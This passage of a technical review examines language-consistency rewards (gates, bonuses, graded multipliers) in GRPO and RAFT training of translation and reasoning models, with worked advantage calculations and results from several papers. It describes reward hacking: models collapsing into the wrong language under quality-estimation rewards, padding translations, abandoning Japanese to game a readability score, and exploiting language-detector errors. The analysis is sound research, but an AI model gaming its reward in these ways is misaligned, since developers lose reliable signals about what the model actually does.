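WALAR removes the words that MaskLID flags and uses the shortened output *y*′ for both the language check and the alignment score. (The paper's formula for the language check shows the full output *y*, but its text describes *y*′.) A Chinese sentence with a few English words can therefore pass the language check, because the English words are removed before GlotLID runs. But removing them lowers the alignment score. For example, if a 10-word output matches a 10-word source perfectly but three of its words are copied from the source,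 removing those three lowers the score from 1 to 14/17, or 0.82, and the reward by 3.5 points.

### Gates for reasoning models

The same idea works for mathematics problems. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, use this reward:

$$R=\begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format or language is wrong}\\ R_{\mathrm{acc}}\,(1+R_{\mathrm{cta}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*R*_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For *R*_cta, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how closely the intermediate results in the reasoning trace match those in one of the model's own English traces. The language check passes only if the detector finds the question's language, and no other, in both the trace and the answer.

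*LANG* (2026) simplifies this to a reward of 1 if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate reward of 0.1 for an incorrect answer that is in the right language and format and is not repetitive.

The middle step is useful on hard problems. If every answer in a group is incorrect, the *LANG* reward is 0 for all of them, so it doesn't favor answers in the requested language. The other two rewards still give those answers a higher score.

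### Bonuses and the condition of a correct answer

A language bonus adds to the reward when the output is in the requested language. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with such a bonus as a comparison for their gate, giving 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. A model can get this bonus without solving the problem, by writing anything in the requested language.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, discuss this problem for rewards in general. When one goal is much easier than another, they found, a model often concentrates on the easy one even if it carries less weight. One remedy is to count the easier reward *r*_k only if the harder one, *r*_l, reaches a threshold *h*:

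$$r_k'=\begin{cases} r_k & \text{if } r_l\ge h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, apply this rule to language. Their reward is

$$R=c\left(1+\tfrac12 f+\tfrac12 l\right)$$

where *c*, *f* and *l* are each 1 or 0 for a correct answer, the right format and the rewarded language. In some of their experiments the rewarded language is that of the question, and in others it is English. They write that the condition avoided problems from their preliminary experiments, in which training in low-resource languages collapsed or overfitted to the format reward.

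The table compares the rewards for an answer in the right format.

| Answer | Zhang and colleagues, gate | *LANG* | *R3S* | 0.9 + 0.1 bonus | Dobler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right language | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct, wrong language | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect, right language | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Incorrect, wrong language | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

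The main difference is in the second row, where the answer is correct but in the wrong language. A gate gives this answer no more reward than an incorrect one, while either bonus still gives it most of the full reward.

### Graded language terms

A graded term depends on how far the text matches the requested language, for example on the share of words in that language. The simplest version adds this share, multiplied by a weight, to the reward. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) instead multiplies the whole reward by a language score:

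$$R=m_{\mathrm{lang}}\; g_{\mathrm{fmt}}\left(0.5\,r_t+0.5\,\overline{r_a}\right)$$

The multiplier *m*_lang ranges from 0 to 1 and covers both language and script, while *g*_fmt is 1 if the format is right and 0 if not. The part in parentheses gives equal weight to task success and an average of three other scores, two of which concern length. An output with a multiplier of 0 gets no reward, however good it is otherwise.

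A graded term can help when a model constantly mixes languages. Suppose four correct answers to a Cantonese question have multipliers of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A strict gate would reject all four and give them the same reward. The multiplier ranks them, so training can move the model toward more Cantonese before it has written a fully Cantonese answer. The drawback is that a mixed answer still earns part of the reward.

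Multiplying the rest of the reward by a language score is only safe if the rest cannot be negative. If output entirely in the wrong language gets a MetricX score of −4 and a language score of 0, the product is 0, which is the best possible reward. Adding 25 to the MetricX score before multiplying would fix this.

### A worked example in GRPO

The size of a language term matters in GRPO because the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards in each group. In this invented example, which leaves out the alignment score for simplicity, a model produces four translations of one sentence. Two are in the right language and have MetricX scores of −4 and −5. The other two are in the wrong language and have scores of −2 and −3.

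Without a language check, the mean reward is −3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12. Both wrong-language outputs have positive advantages, so training makes the wrong language more likely. With a gate at −25, the rewards become −4, −5, −25 and −25, with a mean of −14.75 and a standard deviation of 10.26. The table shows the advantages for these two rules and three others.

| Rule | Right, −4 | Right, −5 | Wrong, −2 | Wrong, −3 | Gap between the two right outputs |
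|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language check | −0.45 | −1.34 | +1.34 | +0.45 | 0.89 |
| Bonus of 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Bonus of 5 | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 | 0.63 |
| Gate at −25 | +1.05 | +0.95 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| Separate scaling, language weight 2 | +1.55 | +0.66 | −0.66 | −1.55 | 0.89 |

The gate corrects the language, but it shrinks the gap between the two right-language outputs from 0.89 to 0.10. The update therefore makes both more likely by nearly the same amount, even though one is the better translation. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, describes the general cause, which is that when several rewards are summed before scaling, the ones that vary most can dominate the advantage.

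A single wrong-language output can shrink the differences between the normalized scores of right-language outputs. In a group of eight, suppose four right-language outputs score −4, three score −5, and one wrong-language output scores −25. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, the gap between a −4 and a −5 is only 0.15. If the eighth output were also in the right language and scored −5, the gap would be 2.00.

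The quality signal therefore returns as wrong-language outputs become rare. If 10% of outputs are in the wrong language and they occur at random, about 43% of groups of eight contain none. At 1%, the figure is 92%. A gate thus trains the model mostly on language at first and mostly on quality later. In WALAR, alignment differences can amount to several points, so they should still affect training in the early phase more than small MetricX differences do.

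Not dividing by the standard deviation, as Dobler and colleagues do, would not solve the problem in this example. The gap between the right-language outputs would stay at 1, but the gap between the two languages would be about 20, so quality would still make up only a small part of the update. Their reward does not have this imbalance, because the language bonus is worth half as much as a correct answer.

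Separate scaling, the method proposed in *GDPO*, is more promising. It computes one advantage from the quality scores and another from the language check, then adds them with chosen weights. The table omits a final step that rescales the totals across the whole batch. With a language weight of 2, both right-language outputs have positive advantages and the gap stays at 0.89. With a weight of 1, however, the better wrong-language output would have an advantage of +0.34 and the worse right-language one −0.34. *GDPO* tests the method on tool use, mathematics and programming, so its value for language control is still an open question.

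### How large a bonus has to be

A bonus works only if it exceeds what the model gains by switching language. In the example, the wrong-language outputs average −2.5 and the right-language ones −4.5, so the bonus must be more than 2. At exactly 2, the averages are equal and training favors neither language. To score every right-language output above every wrong-language one, the bonus must be more than 3, the difference between the best wrong-language score (−2) and the worst right-language score (−5).

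The gain from switching languages varies from sentence to sentence. For the doorbell sentence, even a bonus of 3 would not have lifted the flawed Chinese translation above the English paraphrase. A bonus of more than 25 would be large enough for every case on the MetricX scale, but it would shrink the quality signal as much as the gate does. In the example, a bonus of 25 leaves a gap of only 0.09. A moderate bonus keeps more of the quality signal but may be too small for some sentences or languages.

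For reasoning models, the gain from switching is usually higher accuracy. Let *a*_e be the model's accuracy when it reasons in English and *a*_t its accuracy in the requested language. With 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the language, the requested language earns more on average if

$$0.9\,a_t+0.1>0.9\,a_e$$

which means that its accuracy must be less than about 11 percentage points below that of English. With Dobler and colleagues' reward and the right format, the condition is

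$$2\,a_t>1.5\,a_e$$

so accuracy in the requested language must be more than 75% of accuracy in English. If the model solves 60% of problems in English, it must solve more than 49% in the requested language under the first rule and 45% under the second. On harder problems, where it solves 20% in English, the thresholds are 9% and 15%. Paying the bonus only for correct answers therefore gives weaker protection against switching on hard problems.

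Zhang and colleagues' gate has no such threshold. Even an incorrect answer in the requested language earns 0, compared with −1 for any answer in English. In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the 0.1 bonus never answered in the requested language in any of the five training languages. With the gate, it did so 99% of the time. *R3S* reports that a similar bonus on the same base model failed completely only for Korean. The bonus may have been too small for Korean, or the model may have produced too little Korean at the start for the bonus to have any effect.

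### Why the model must already use the language

GRPO can only reinforce what the model produces. If all the outputs in a group are in the wrong language, a gate gives them all the same reward. Each reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model's choice of language. With a bonus instead of a gate, no output receives the bonus, but the quality scores still differ, so training reinforces the highest-scoring wrong-language outputs.

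A single right-language output changes this. If seven of eight outputs receive the gate's minimum and the eighth scores higher, the eighth has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and the others have −0.38 each, no matter how much higher the eighth scores. A gate can therefore quickly amplify a language the model rarely uses, but at first it reinforces poor translations in that language as strongly as excellent ones.

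How often this happens depends on the share *s* of outputs that are already in the right language. If they occur at random, the chance that a group of *G* outputs contains at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^G$$

For groups of eight, this probability is 57% when *s* is 10%, 18% when it is 2.5%, and less than 1% when it is 0.1%. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the question's language only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces already used it. Their bonus also requires a correct answer, so at 2.5%, fewer than 18% of groups would contain an output that earns it.

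Developers have several ways to meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on about 20,000 correct solutions written in the five training languages. They then sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions where at least one answer was correct and in the right language and at least one was not. Each remaining question therefore has a good chance of producing useful differences in training.

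Liu and colleagues filtered their translation data in a similar way. They trained WALAR only on language directions where the starting model scored between 1 and 20 spBLEU, to leave out those that were too easy or too hard. Wrong-language output usually scores close to zero on spBLEU, so the lower limit probably also removed directions in which the model almost never used the requested language.

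The *R3S* method instead gives the model a hint during training. When all of the model's answers to a translated problem are incorrect, the method adds about 200 tokens (word pieces) from one of the model's own correct English solutions to the prompt and has the model try again in the target language. This produced at least one correct answer for roughly 70% to 80% of these problems. The language check has to remain in the reward because the method was designed for incorrect answers, and a hint in English could encourage the model to continue in English.

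## Translation training with and without the language check

The most direct way to test a language check is to train the same translation model with and without the check in its reward. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* reported this comparison for 12 settings in 2024, but its penalty covered implausible length as well as the wrong language. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a language gate on its own. In both studies, training on a QE score alone could ruin a working translation model by making it write in the wrong language. Other models have improved when trained on similar scores without any check, so the danger depends on the model and the reward.

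### A penalty for language and length

He and colleagues combined three QE models, two translation models and two sets of languages. The QE models were COMET-QE-DA, which was trained on direct assessment ratings, COMET-QE-MQM, which was trained further on errors marked by professionals, and UniTE-MUP. The translation models were Llama-2-7B, a general language model trained mainly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model for 200 languages.

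Each model learned four translation directions at once. The high-resource set paired English with German and Chinese, and the low-resource set paired Ukrainian with English and Czech. The models first trained on existing translations, with 2 million sentence pairs for the high-resource set and 200,000 for the low-resource set. RAFT then trained them on their own best-scoring translations, so this stage required only source sentences.

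RAFT can spread an error quickly. If a wrong-language output gets the highest reward in its group of eight, the model trains on it and produces more like it in the next round. He et al. found that wrong-language and wrong-length outputs could stay rare through the early and middle stages of training and then surge.

The table shows average BLEURT scores, multiplied by 100. Each pair of numbers gives the result without the penalty, then with it.

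| Translation model and languages | Before RAFT | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7, 70.3 | 70.5, 70.9 | 69.4, 70.1 |
| Llama-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6, 69.5 | 61.5, 64.8 | 68.6, 69.0 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7, 63.1 | 68.9, 69.4 | 61.0, 60.5 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4, 65.9 | 51.9, 65.6 | 39.4, 65.8 |

NLLB collapsed on the low-resource languages with all three QE models, and the penalty prevented the collapse every time. In seven of the other nine settings, the penalty changed the average score by less than a point, lowering it slightly in two of them. For NLLB on high-resource languages with UniTE-MUP, training did not beat the starting model with or without the penalty. The team suspected the cause was errors that its rules did not cover, such as invented content.

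COMET did not detect the collapse, even though it uses a reference translation. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, NLLB's average COMET score on the low-resource languages rose from 71.2 to 73.6, while its BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors. With the penalty, COMET reached 79.3 and BLEURT 65.9.

Without the penalty, English-to-Ukrainian translation improved from 70.2 to 72.5 on BLEURT, but the other three directions collapsed. For Czech to Ukrainian, a developer who relied on COMET would have chosen the wrong model, because the collapsed model scored 73.8 and the one trained with the penalty scored 72.0. On BLEURT, the collapsed model scored 30.1 and the other 55.1. On chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a reference, they scored 10.3 and 43.3.

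The penalty combined the language check with a length rule, so these results don't show the effect of the language check alone. The length rule was strict. About half of the human translations in the parallel training data would have failed it, because its window covered only the most common half of their length ratios. The team saw severe language errors in the collapsed NLLB outputs, so the language check probably accounted for much of the penalty's effect there. Either part could explain the mostly small gains for Llama-2.

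The human evaluation does not settle this either. Professional translators rated the penalty-trained Llama-2 at least as good as its starting version in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. They did not compare it with a model trained without the penalty, and these were not the languages on which NLLB collapsed.

### Testing the gate alone

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model built to translate among more than 100 languages. They trained three versions on the same source sentences, each with a different reward: the MetricX score alone, MetricX with the language gate, and the full WALAR reward, which adds word alignment. They tested each version on FLORES-101 in 1,414 translation directions, into and out of English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili.

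The quality scores below are for translation out of these seven languages. The asterisk in xCOMET* means that any output GlotLID identifies as being in the wrong language gets the minimum score of 0. Lengths are in tokens.

| Reward in training | Wrong-language output | Average length | spBLEU | xCOMET* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.02 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| QE only | 92.43% | 40.00 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
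| QE and language gate | 3.96% | 79.09 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65.24 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.04 | n/a | n/a |

With QE alone, wrong-language output rose from about one translation in 13 to more than nine in ten. The starting rate was high enough for GRPO to reinforce these outputs. If they occurred at random, about 47% of groups of eight translations would contain at least one.

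After QE-only training, 7.57% of the outputs were in the requested language, yet the average xCOMET* was 0.01. Either those translations were nearly worthless too, or most were in languages xCOMET does not support, which the team left out of xCOMET*. In both cases, the model was no longer useful as a translator.

Adding the gate reduced wrong-language output to 3.96%, about half the starting rate, and raised xCOMET* by 5.11 points. Part of that gain came from outputs that moved into the right language and so no longer scored 0. Dividing the average xCOMET* before and after training by the share of outputs in the right language gives a rough estimate of those outputs' quality, which rose from about 71.2 to 73.8. By that estimate, about half of the gain came from better translations and half from fewer zeros.

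However, the gated model scored lower on spBLEU than the starting model. The score fell from 15.73 to 12.38 for translation out of the seven languages and from 18.81 to 13.71 for translation into them. The gate prevented the collapse, but training on the gated reward still made the translations less like the references.

### Why the gated model lost ground on spBLEU

Liu and colleagues blame over-translation, the addition of material that is not in the source. The gate cannot detect it, and MetricX may barely penalize it, as in the gymnastics example. The model could therefore still make this error with little penalty after the gate had blocked wrong-language output.

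The translation lengths support this explanation. The gated model's translations averaged 79 tokens, 27% more than the human references. Adding word alignment to the reward cut the average to 65 tokens, 5% more than the references, and raised spBLEU to 18.11. For translation into the seven languages, it raised spBLEU from 13.71 to 20.87.

Length alone cannot explain why the gated model did worse than the starting model, whose outputs were even longer, averaging 83 tokens. A few extremely long outputs may have raised the starting model's average while most of its translations were normal, and the gated model may have padded many sentences moderately. The averages don't show whether this happened. The 40-token average for QE-only training is also hard to interpret, because the same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others.

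xCOMET* would not have revealed the problem. It scored the gated model slightly above the full WALAR model, at 70.84 against 70.25. (The paper's text credits the full reward with the best result on both metrics, but its own figures contradict this.) The case for word alignment therefore depends mainly on spBLEU and the lengths.

### Choosing the weight of word alignment

The team also trained LLaMAX with six different weights for the alignment score. With a weight of 0, the reward contains only MetricX and the gate. The results below are averages over both directions on the FLORES-101 validation set. MetricX* gives wrong-language output the minimum score of −25.

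| Weight | spBLEU | MetricX* | xCOMET* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

Most of the benefit came from including word alignment at all. A weight of 5 gave 80% of the spBLEU gain seen at a weight of 20, as well as the highest xCOMET* score. MetricX* was best at a weight of 0, which is unsurprising because MetricX was then the only quality score in the reward.

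Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more. They argue that its fixed rules suit low-resource languages better than a learned model does, and that training on one neural metric can inflate scores on others. Those are good reasons, but the choice is close. Moving from 5 to 20 gains 1.39 points on spBLEU and loses 1.46 on xCOMET*. By the thresholds of Kocmi and colleagues, the loss is stronger evidence than the gain, because it exceeds the 1.24 threshold for the largest xCOMET, while the gain falls short of the 2.46 threshold for spBLEU. However, those thresholds come from ordinary comparisons between systems, and xCOMET may be less reliable after training on a similar metric.

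The three-point drop in spBLEU at a weight of 25 suggests that too much word alignment is also harmful. The model might, for example, translate too literally to match more words, but the scores don't show the cause.

### Results across three base models

Liu and colleagues applied the full reward to two other models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's TranslateGemma-4B. The averages below cover all tested directions for spBLEU and the supported languages for the other two metrics.

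| Model | spBLEU before and after | xCOMET* before and after | MetricX* before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75, 14.25 | 54.06, 57.90 | −11.79, −10.42 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01, 16.97 | 63.16, 66.14 | −8.32, −6.75 |
| LLaMAX3-8B | 17.27, 19.49 | 64.97, 71.34 | −7.42, −5.40 |

WALAR improved all three models on all three metrics, but the spBLEU gains for Qwen3 and TranslateGemma were small. Even LLaMAX's gain of 2.22 is slightly below the 2.46-point threshold. NLLB-200-1.3B, an older and much smaller translation model, still had a clear lead on spBLEU for these languages, at 24.32.

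The gains were largest where the starting model had the most trouble. LLaMAX barely improved when translating into English, from 32.24 to 32.56 spBLEU, and 99.7% of its outputs had been in English before training. For translation into Swahili, spBLEU rose from 13.21 to 17.15, and the language consistency rate rose from 83% to nearly 100%. Averaged over translation from English into all the other languages, consistency rose only from 90.3% to 92.7%. (These averages include languages absent from WALAR training.)

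A simpler method achieved much of the spBLEU gain without GRPO. The team sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward and fine-tuned LLaMAX on the results. This method, which resembles a single round of RAFT, reached 18.82 spBLEU, about 70% of the way from the starting score to the GRPO result, but its xCOMET* score of 67.27 was only 36% of the way. The reward is therefore useful for selecting training data as well as for reinforcement learning.

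Native speakers compared translations from LLaMAX before and after WALAR training, without knowing which model produced which. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, rated the two equal in 34% and preferred the starting model in 24%. For English to Kannada, the shares were 51%, 39% and 10%. These comparisons support the full reward, but the raters did not see translations from the model trained with the gate alone.

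### When the reward and the test share a tool

WALAR uses GlotLID and MetricX in both its reward and its evaluation. GlotLID identifies the outputs that the gate rejects during training. In the evaluation, it measures the wrong-language rate and identifies the outputs that receive the minimum score on the starred metrics. If the model learned to write text that GlotLID mislabels, the reported rate would fall even though readers still received the wrong language. MetricX provides most of the reward's quality score and also scores the finished model, but it uses a human reference only in the evaluation.

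xCOMET is not part of the reward, but it is not fully independent. He and colleagues point out that most open QE models and evaluation metrics learn from the same WMT human ratings. Training that exploits a weakness in one can therefore raise the score on another, as happened with COMET when NLLB collapsed.

spBLEU avoids the problem because it uses neither a language detector nor a neural scorer. It confirms the main findings of the WALAR ablation: QE-only training reduced it from 15.73 to 1.47, the gate prevented most of that loss, and word alignment raised it above the starting score. The final spBLEU figure may be slightly flattering, since the team used the same metric to choose the alignment weight. It made that choice on separate validation sentences, however, and the gap between 12.38 and 18.11 is too large for this to explain.

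The human ratings are also independent of the reward. Gemini 3 Flash, the prompted judge, is only a partial check because GlotLID's verdicts also affect its average score. For LLaMAX, that average rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100, but some of the rise could come from those verdicts.

The evidence is weakest for the gate's effect on the starting model's own language errors. GlotLID is the only evidence for the drop from 7.67% to 3.96%, and spBLEU also fell in that comparison. A second detector, or a reader checking a sample of the outputs, could show how much of the improvement is real. The difference between 3.96% and 4.44% is too small to show that word alignment made language control worse.

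He and colleagues' main result does not have this problem, because neither BLEURT nor chrF was part of the reward, and chrF is not trained on human ratings. On the low-resource languages, NLLB's average chrF was 39.5 before training, 20.7 after training without the penalty, and 49.8 after training with it.

### Models that improved without a language check

The most direct counterexample uses the same NLLB model that collapsed in He and colleagues' experiments. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained the 600-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions with GRPO to translate from English into 13 languages. The reward was the average of a CometKiwi score and the similarity between the source and output vectors from LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model. Neither score takes the requested language as input, and the reward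 had no separate language term.

Both versions still improved in all 13 languages on chrF++, a form of chrF that also counts matching words. The largest gain was 5.03 points for Traditional Chinese, where the starting model was weak partly because it confused Traditional with Simplified Chinese. A shift to a different language should have lowered chrF++ sharply, especially where the scripts differ, but small shifts could be missed in the averages. For Yoruba, the larger model gained only 0.12 points on chrF++ and its COMET score fell slightly, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of reward hacking.

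Several differences could explain why this NLLB model did not collapse. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues updated only small add-on matrices, left the original weights frozen and penalized drift from the starting model. By contrast, He and colleagues used no such penalty and first retrained their model on a limited set of parallel data. That retrained model already translated poorly in some directions, with a BLEURT score of 43.4 for Czech to Ukrainian, and may have produced more wrong-language output for RAFT to select. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

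Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, compared five rewards on one starting model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that writes out its reasoning before it translates. None of the rewards included a separate language check. Two were familiar metrics, BLEURT and CometKiwi. The team trained the other three on Chinese–English translations:

- BT-RM learned from pairs of translations which one was better.
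- PQM-GenRM writes an analysis of a single translation and then scores it.
- GRRM analyzes and ranks all the translations in a group together.

The table shows average results for translation from English into seven other European languages, with Chinese to English for comparison. The judge scores come from a prompted language model.

| Reward | English to seven languages, BLEURT | English to seven languages, judge | Chinese to English, BLEURT |
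|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.14 | 65.71 | 67.07 |
| BLEURT | 66.55 | 82.00 | 68.71 |
| CometKiwi | 61.44 | 75.40 | 68.69 |
| BT-RM | 56.53 | 64.93 | 68.06 |
| PQM-GenRM | 27.53 | 8.15 | 68.63 |
| GRRM | 64.65 | 83.86 | 67.41 |

Yang and colleagues report that models trained with BT-RM and PQM-GenRM tended to answer in English when the user had asked for another language. With PQM-GenRM, this ruined translation out of English but did no visible harm to translation into English, since English was the requested language. A developer who tested only Chinese to English would have seen an improvement. They describe both models as failing catastrophically, but BT-RM's average across these seven languages fell by less than a point.

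Training with CometKiwi, the only standard QE model among the five, raised both scores, so training on QE alone does not always lead to a collapse. The choice of languages may have helped, since Yang and colleagues trained on ten widely used languages, while Liu and colleagues deliberately chose directions in which LLaMAX was weak. If a model almost always answers in the requested language, GRPO has few wrong-language outputs to reinforce. However, CometKiwi raised the scores less than BLEURT and GRRM did, and wrong-language output could have risen slightly without showing in the average scores.

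GRRM's success suggests that a scorer can sometimes discourage language errors without a detector. Yang and colleagues attribute this success to comparing all the translations in a group. An English answer may be easier to recognize as a mistake beside three German ones than on its own. That advantage would disappear if every answer in the group were in English.

### Reference translations as a safeguard

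*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to translate a sentence and then edit its own draft. Because they had parallel data, they could combine CometKiwi with an overlap score in the reward, using chrF++ for Finnish and Turkish and BLEU for Chinese. On one English–Finnish test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 40.74 to 45.29 on chrF++ and from 41.27 to 62.49 on CometKiwi. Both scores were part of the reward, but chrF++ would be unlikely to rise if the model had moved away from Finnish.

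This result does not show that CometKiwi is safe on its own. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a model trained on a semantic score without an overlap score produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. The remedy was to combine COMET with BLEU, and models with 7 and 14 billion parameters then improved on both kinds of score during training.

Scoring against a reference translation is not enough to keep a model in the target language if another part of the reward outweighs it. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce easily readable Japanese translations, using BLEURT to score accuracy and the program jReadability to score reading ease. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it output a simple English paraphrase of the English source. jReadability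 scored the paraphrase 0.99, and BLEURT still gave it 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a Japanese translation.

The cause was the difference in spread described earlier for language gates. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, Ichihara and colleagues show that the correlation between one reward *R*ᵢ and the GRPO advantage *A* is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no influence on training. jReadability consistently varied more than BLEURT in the team's training run with Sarashina, a Japanese model.

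MO-GRPO scales each reward separately before adding them, much like *GDPO*. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, both correlations become 0.71. Llama's average BLEURT score for English to Japanese was 0.65 before training, 0.60 after ordinary GRPO and 0.66 after MO-GRPO. A prompted judge that considered both accuracy and readability preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the starting model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO. Sarashina, trained on the same two rewards, beat its starting version 66% of the time under ordinary GRPO, although its BLEURT score fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

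## Errors of the language detector and how models exploit them

A language check in the reward is only as reliable as its detector, which can make two kinds of error. The detector can reject output that is in the requested language (a false alarm), which takes reward away from good answers. It can also accept output in the wrong language (a miss), which lets a model drift into another language without a penalty.

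### How accurate detectors are

Detectors do very well on clean text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on FLORES+, an extended version of the FLORES translations, and on web text that native speakers had labeled. The table shows four detectors' average F1 scores on the languages each one supports. Both false alarms and misses lower F1.

| Detector | FLORES+ | Web text |
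|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| fastText (the NLLB version) | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |

The columns cover different languages, so the table does not rank the detectors. On 76 languages shared by seven of the detectors, with all the test sets combined, GlotLID scored highest at 91.6, followed by CLD2 at 84.7. Some of the drop on web text may also come from mismatched labels, such as "Arabic" and "Standard Arabic". WALAR's outputs are translations of news sentences, so they should be closer to the clean test than to the web test.

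Accuracy also depends on how much text is available in a language. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) sorted languages into six groups by available data. On FLORES sentences, GlotLID scored 99.7 for the best-resourced group and 87.1 for the least-resourced. On SMOL, another set of professional translations, it scored only 55.3 for the least-resourced group. One likely reason is that GlotLID's training data for many rare languages is mainly Bible translations, as Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out, and everyday writing differs from these.

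*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports how well detectors recognize one language, Somali. A Somali speaker labeled 200 lines of text, 40 of them as Somali. GlotLID recognized 29 of the 40, or 72.5%, and fastText's older 176-language model recognized 3. GlotLID labeled the other 11 as African languages such as Oromo, Wolof and Kinyarwanda. The oldest detector in the test, langdetect, had the highest F1 score, but its lead over GlotLID was too small to be meaningful with so few lines.

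A detector that covers few languages also mislabels text in the languages it leaves out, often as a close relative. *FineWeb2* (2025), which collected web text for training language models, chose the GlotLID detector partly because it covers many languages, which reduces these errors.

Newer detectors have brought modest gains. *What Language is This?* (2026) introduces UniLID, which wrongly assigned text to a language about 25% less often than a fastText model trained on the same data. ConLID, designed for unfamiliar kinds of text, scored 94.1 on FLORES but 59.2 on tweets in Ojo and colleagues' test. General-purpose language models are not an obvious replacement. In Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5, now an old model, scored close to GlotLID on the 76 shared languages (91.8 against 93.5) but far below it on African languages (66.6 against 90.6).

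### Related languages, names and short texts

A detector can have a high average score and still do very poorly on languages with close relatives. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) compared their new detector with GlotLID on several groups of closely related languages. The table shows the share of each language's texts that each detector recognized.

| Language and text | GlotLID | OpenLID-v3 |
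|---|---|---|
| Swedish, edited sentences | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Norwegian Bokmål, edited sentences | 90.5% | 87.0% |
| Danish, edited sentences | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk, edited sentences | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| Croatian, parliamentary debates | 90.5% | 79.2% |
| Bosnian, parliamentary debates | 43.8% | 47.7% |
| Serbian in Latin script, parliamentary debates | 31.6% | 53.8% |
| Serbian in Latin script, Twitter users | 24.5% | 30.9% |
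| Serbian in Latin script, web documents | 3.6% | 50.0% |

The web documents are an unusually hard sample because most are texts that an earlier version of OpenLID mislabeled. But GlotLID recognized fewer than a third of the Serbian texts in all three sets.

Some of these errors occur in texts that have no single correct label. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are largely mutually intelligible, and about a fifth of the errors the team examined in the debates were in texts that contained nothing to distinguish the three. A Norwegian speaker who checked a set of Nynorsk samples found that 40% were also valid Bokmål. A check that accepts only one label will reject some good text in such languages.

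Dialects cause a similar problem. When a prompt asks for Arabic, a detector may label a good answer as Egyptian Arabic, and a simple comparison of labels would then reject it. People disagree about these labels too. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' annotators gave two different labels to 2,043 web lines, and for 1,218 of those lines both labels were kinds of Arabic.

Names, titles and dates mislead detectors because they look much the same in many languages. GlotLID labeled an English list of football tags ("Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F.") as Banjar, a language of Indonesia, and the English title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans. Fedorova and colleagues found similar errors with a Norwegian delivery date and with foreign place names. Short texts are the hardest to identify because they may contain no other clues to the language.

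Formulas and computer code are not in any human language, but most detectors have to give them a language label anyway. OpenLID-v2 labeled much of this material in a large web collection as Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. OpenLID-v3 has a separate label for text that is not language. A reward for mathematics needs a similar category, or it may penalize a reasoning trace for its equations.

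### What a false alarm costs

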